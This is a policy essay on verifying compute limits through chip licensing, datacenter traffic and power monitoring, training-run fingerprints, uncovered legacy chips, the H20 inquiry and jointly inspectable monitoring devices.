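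The regulator would have to trust the chip's firmware and memory, and the chip's owner would have to trust the regulator. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licenses. The regulator could also shut down a foreign datacenter by refusing to renew its licenses, so foreign buyers would depend on the US government much as a carrier with Huawei equipment depends on Huawei.

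Nvidia opposes kill switches in its chips because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company said in December 2025 that its new location-tracking software had no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Nvidia's argument is strongest against a secret switch. Outside experts could test an openly documented license system, but it would still attract hackers.

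### Measuring what the chips are doing

In a typical training run, thousands of accelerators repeatedly calculate for a moment and then exchange results, so the site's network traffic and power use rise and fall in a regular pattern. Accelerators that answer users' questions work in smaller groups and exchange less data.

An inspector could measure the traffic with optical splitters, pieces of glass that divert some of the light from a fiber to a measuring device. Sensors on the power cables could record electricity use. Technicians could fit both in an existing datacenter without changing its chips, ideally while a section was already out of service for component replacement.

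The inspector would have to trust the splitters, sensors and measuring devices, but not the site's switches. A cheaper method is to read the traffic counts that the switches already keep. A removal order could help with this method, because a US regulator would have more reason to believe the counts once the operator had replaced any switches from companies the regulator distrusts.

Measurements of network traffic and power use can both mislead. Encrypting traffic between machines protects model weights, but an inspector can then see only the traffic's volume and timing. An operator can run pointless calculations to smooth out its power use, and may have an innocent reason to, since sudden swings can strain the grid. Some training now consists largely of a model generating answers and learning from the best ones, which looks much like serving users. Power use is therefore better for finding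 an undeclared datacenter than for telling what a declared one is doing.

### Verifying a limit on training

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how governments could check an agreed limit on the size of training runs:

1. They track advanced chips from the factory, so that they know who owns large numbers of them.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that does not reveal the weights but changes if they do.
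3. The developer keeps the data, settings and saved weights from each training run.
4. Inspectors read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the declared training. A fingerprint that matches no declared run suggests a hidden one.

Every government in the agreement would have to trust the chips' records and the computer that repeats the training. A firmware update might be enough for some recent chips, but strong protection against tampering would require new chips.

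Governments could combine several methods so that the system would still work if one of them failed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers, including features in chips, separate monitoring devices and programs for whistleblowers. It cautions that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

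| Plan | What must be trustworthy | Who must trust it | Changes to installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | The chip's key and the outside servers | The exporting government | New software, if the owner installs it |
| Licenses to run | The chip's firmware and memory, and the regulator's key | The regulator and the owner | A firmware update on some recent chips |
| Network and power monitoring | Splitters, sensors and measuring devices | Whoever relies on the readings | None |
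| Limit on training | The chips' records and the computer that repeats the training | Every government in the agreement | A firmware update at best |

### What the uncovered chips could still do

If total computing power keeps doubling every nine months, a rule that applies only to new chips would cover 94% of computing power after three years. The remaining 6% could still support many large training runs.

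Suppose that the world has the equivalent of 30 million H100s when the rule takes effect, and that governments agree nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that.

1. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million = 3.5 × 10^21 operations.
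2. A run at the limit therefore needs 10^26 / (3.5 × 10^21), or about 29,000 chips.
3. After three years, the world has the equivalent of 480 million H100s. The 30 million from before the rule are still uncovered.
4. The run needs only 0.1% of the uncovered chips, and 0.006% of the world's total.

A rule that covered 99.99% of computing power could therefore still miss enough chips for a run that broke the limit. Starting with 3 million old chips instead of 30 million would change little, because the run would then need only 1% of them.

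The old chips would also disappear slowly. If a fifth of them failed or were scrapped each year, half would be left after three years, and the number would take 31 years to fall to 29,000.

A determined group could probably afford 29,000 chips. AI Frontiers describes a $300 million smuggling deal for over 8,000 chips, and at that price 29,000 would cost about $1.1 billion. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced how restricted chips still reach China, including through purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

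Hiding 29,000 H100s would be harder, because with cooling they use about 40 megawatts, which a power company would notice. The group could instead use 10,000 chips for 290 days, which would need only about 14 megawatts.

Better training methods would make hiding easier. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a model that once took 29,000 chips would take about 1,300, which use less than 2 megawatts. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would mean checking more ordinary work.

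An agreement therefore has to deal with the old chips directly. Governments could monitor the largest old sites from the outside and buy up chips from smaller owners. They would first have to find the chips, and random sampling is a poor way to find a small hidden stock. The inventories that operators make for component removal would help if they also listed the accelerators.

If protective features became standard at the end of 2030 instead of 2027, there would be 16 times as much uncovered computing power to find.

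### The H20 inquiry

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible hidden functions in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for location tracking and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Vietnam Star also reports Chinese warnings to Nvidia about tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

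The regulator published no evidence of a hidden function, but Beijing hardly needs such evidence to distrust Nvidia, just as US officials did not need a laboratory finding to distrust Huawei.

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The trackers targeted shipments at high risk of smuggling. The report doesn't show that anyone had altered a chip, but it made China's suspicions easier to believe.

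Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it would not create a surveillance system. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only about credible signs of smuggling or tampering. This may reassure a customer in Malaysia but is unlikely to reassure Beijing, because the companies are American and must obey American law. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, proposed software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China, which is a useful test for export controls but has no benefit for China.

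CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. They probably would not do so in China. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the three US bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It had reportedly already told some state-funded datacenters to remove foreign chips.

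### Devices that both sides can inspect

A monitoring device in a Chinese datacenter would have to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments. The US would worry that China had rigged it to give false readings, and China would worry that the US was using it to steal secrets. In an American datacenter, the fears would be reversed.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a small processor beside each accelerator to check whether the accelerator's work follows agreed rules. A sealed enclosure would protect both from tampering. The design would be public, so experts from any country could look for flaws. But publishing the design wouldn't prove that a finished chip matches it, and adding the processor would require new hardware.

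A separate monitoring box could be simpler because it would only have to count traffic and sign the result. Both countries could therefore make it with older chips, whose larger circuits are easier to examine under a microscope. The inspecting side could bring a batch of boxes and let the host choose at random which to install and which to take apart, a method researchers have studied for nuclear arms control. Or each government could attach its own box to the same fiber and compare results, so that each would need to trust only its own box for an accurate count.

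The host would also need to control what leaves the building. If the box could send only one "yes" or "no" a day, always at the same time, a rigged box would need 256 days to leak a 256-bit encryption key, so an operator that changed its keys every month would be safe from this kind of leak. The box would also have to give false answers to leak the key, and many of them would set off alarms.

No one seems to have publicly tested such a box in a working frontier datacenter. If the box contained a Huawei chip and counted as communications equipment, the FCC's component rule could also keep it out of the United States unless the agreement came with an exemption.

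### Whether removals help or hurt an agreement

Removals could make an agreement harder to reach. As the countries remove each other's products, each loses influence over the other's datacenters and knows less about what is in them. American firmware can't limit training on Huawei's chips, for example. Officials who have spent years calling all of a rival's electronics dangerous may also find it hard to defend a jointly built monitoring device.

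The opposite view is that suspect hardware has to be removed first, even if that delays an agreement, because no agreement can rely on it. If a reading passes through equipment that one side distrusts, that side can dismiss any result it dislikes, and a government caught breaking the limit could blame the other side's parts.

This second argument is convincing when a government monitors domestic datacenters through the datacenters' own switches and controllers. It is much weaker for a treaty. Removing the Chinese parts from an American datacenter gives China no new reason to believe the datacenter's readings, because the building would still be full of American hardware. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese datacenter that had no American chips.

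For a treaty, both governments would do better to build monitoring devices that don't rely on the host's equipment. They could start testing these devices at a few sites now, without waiting for a staged removal that might last until 2031. Any removal already under way should at least leave room for the splitters, since fitting them later would require taking each section out of service again.
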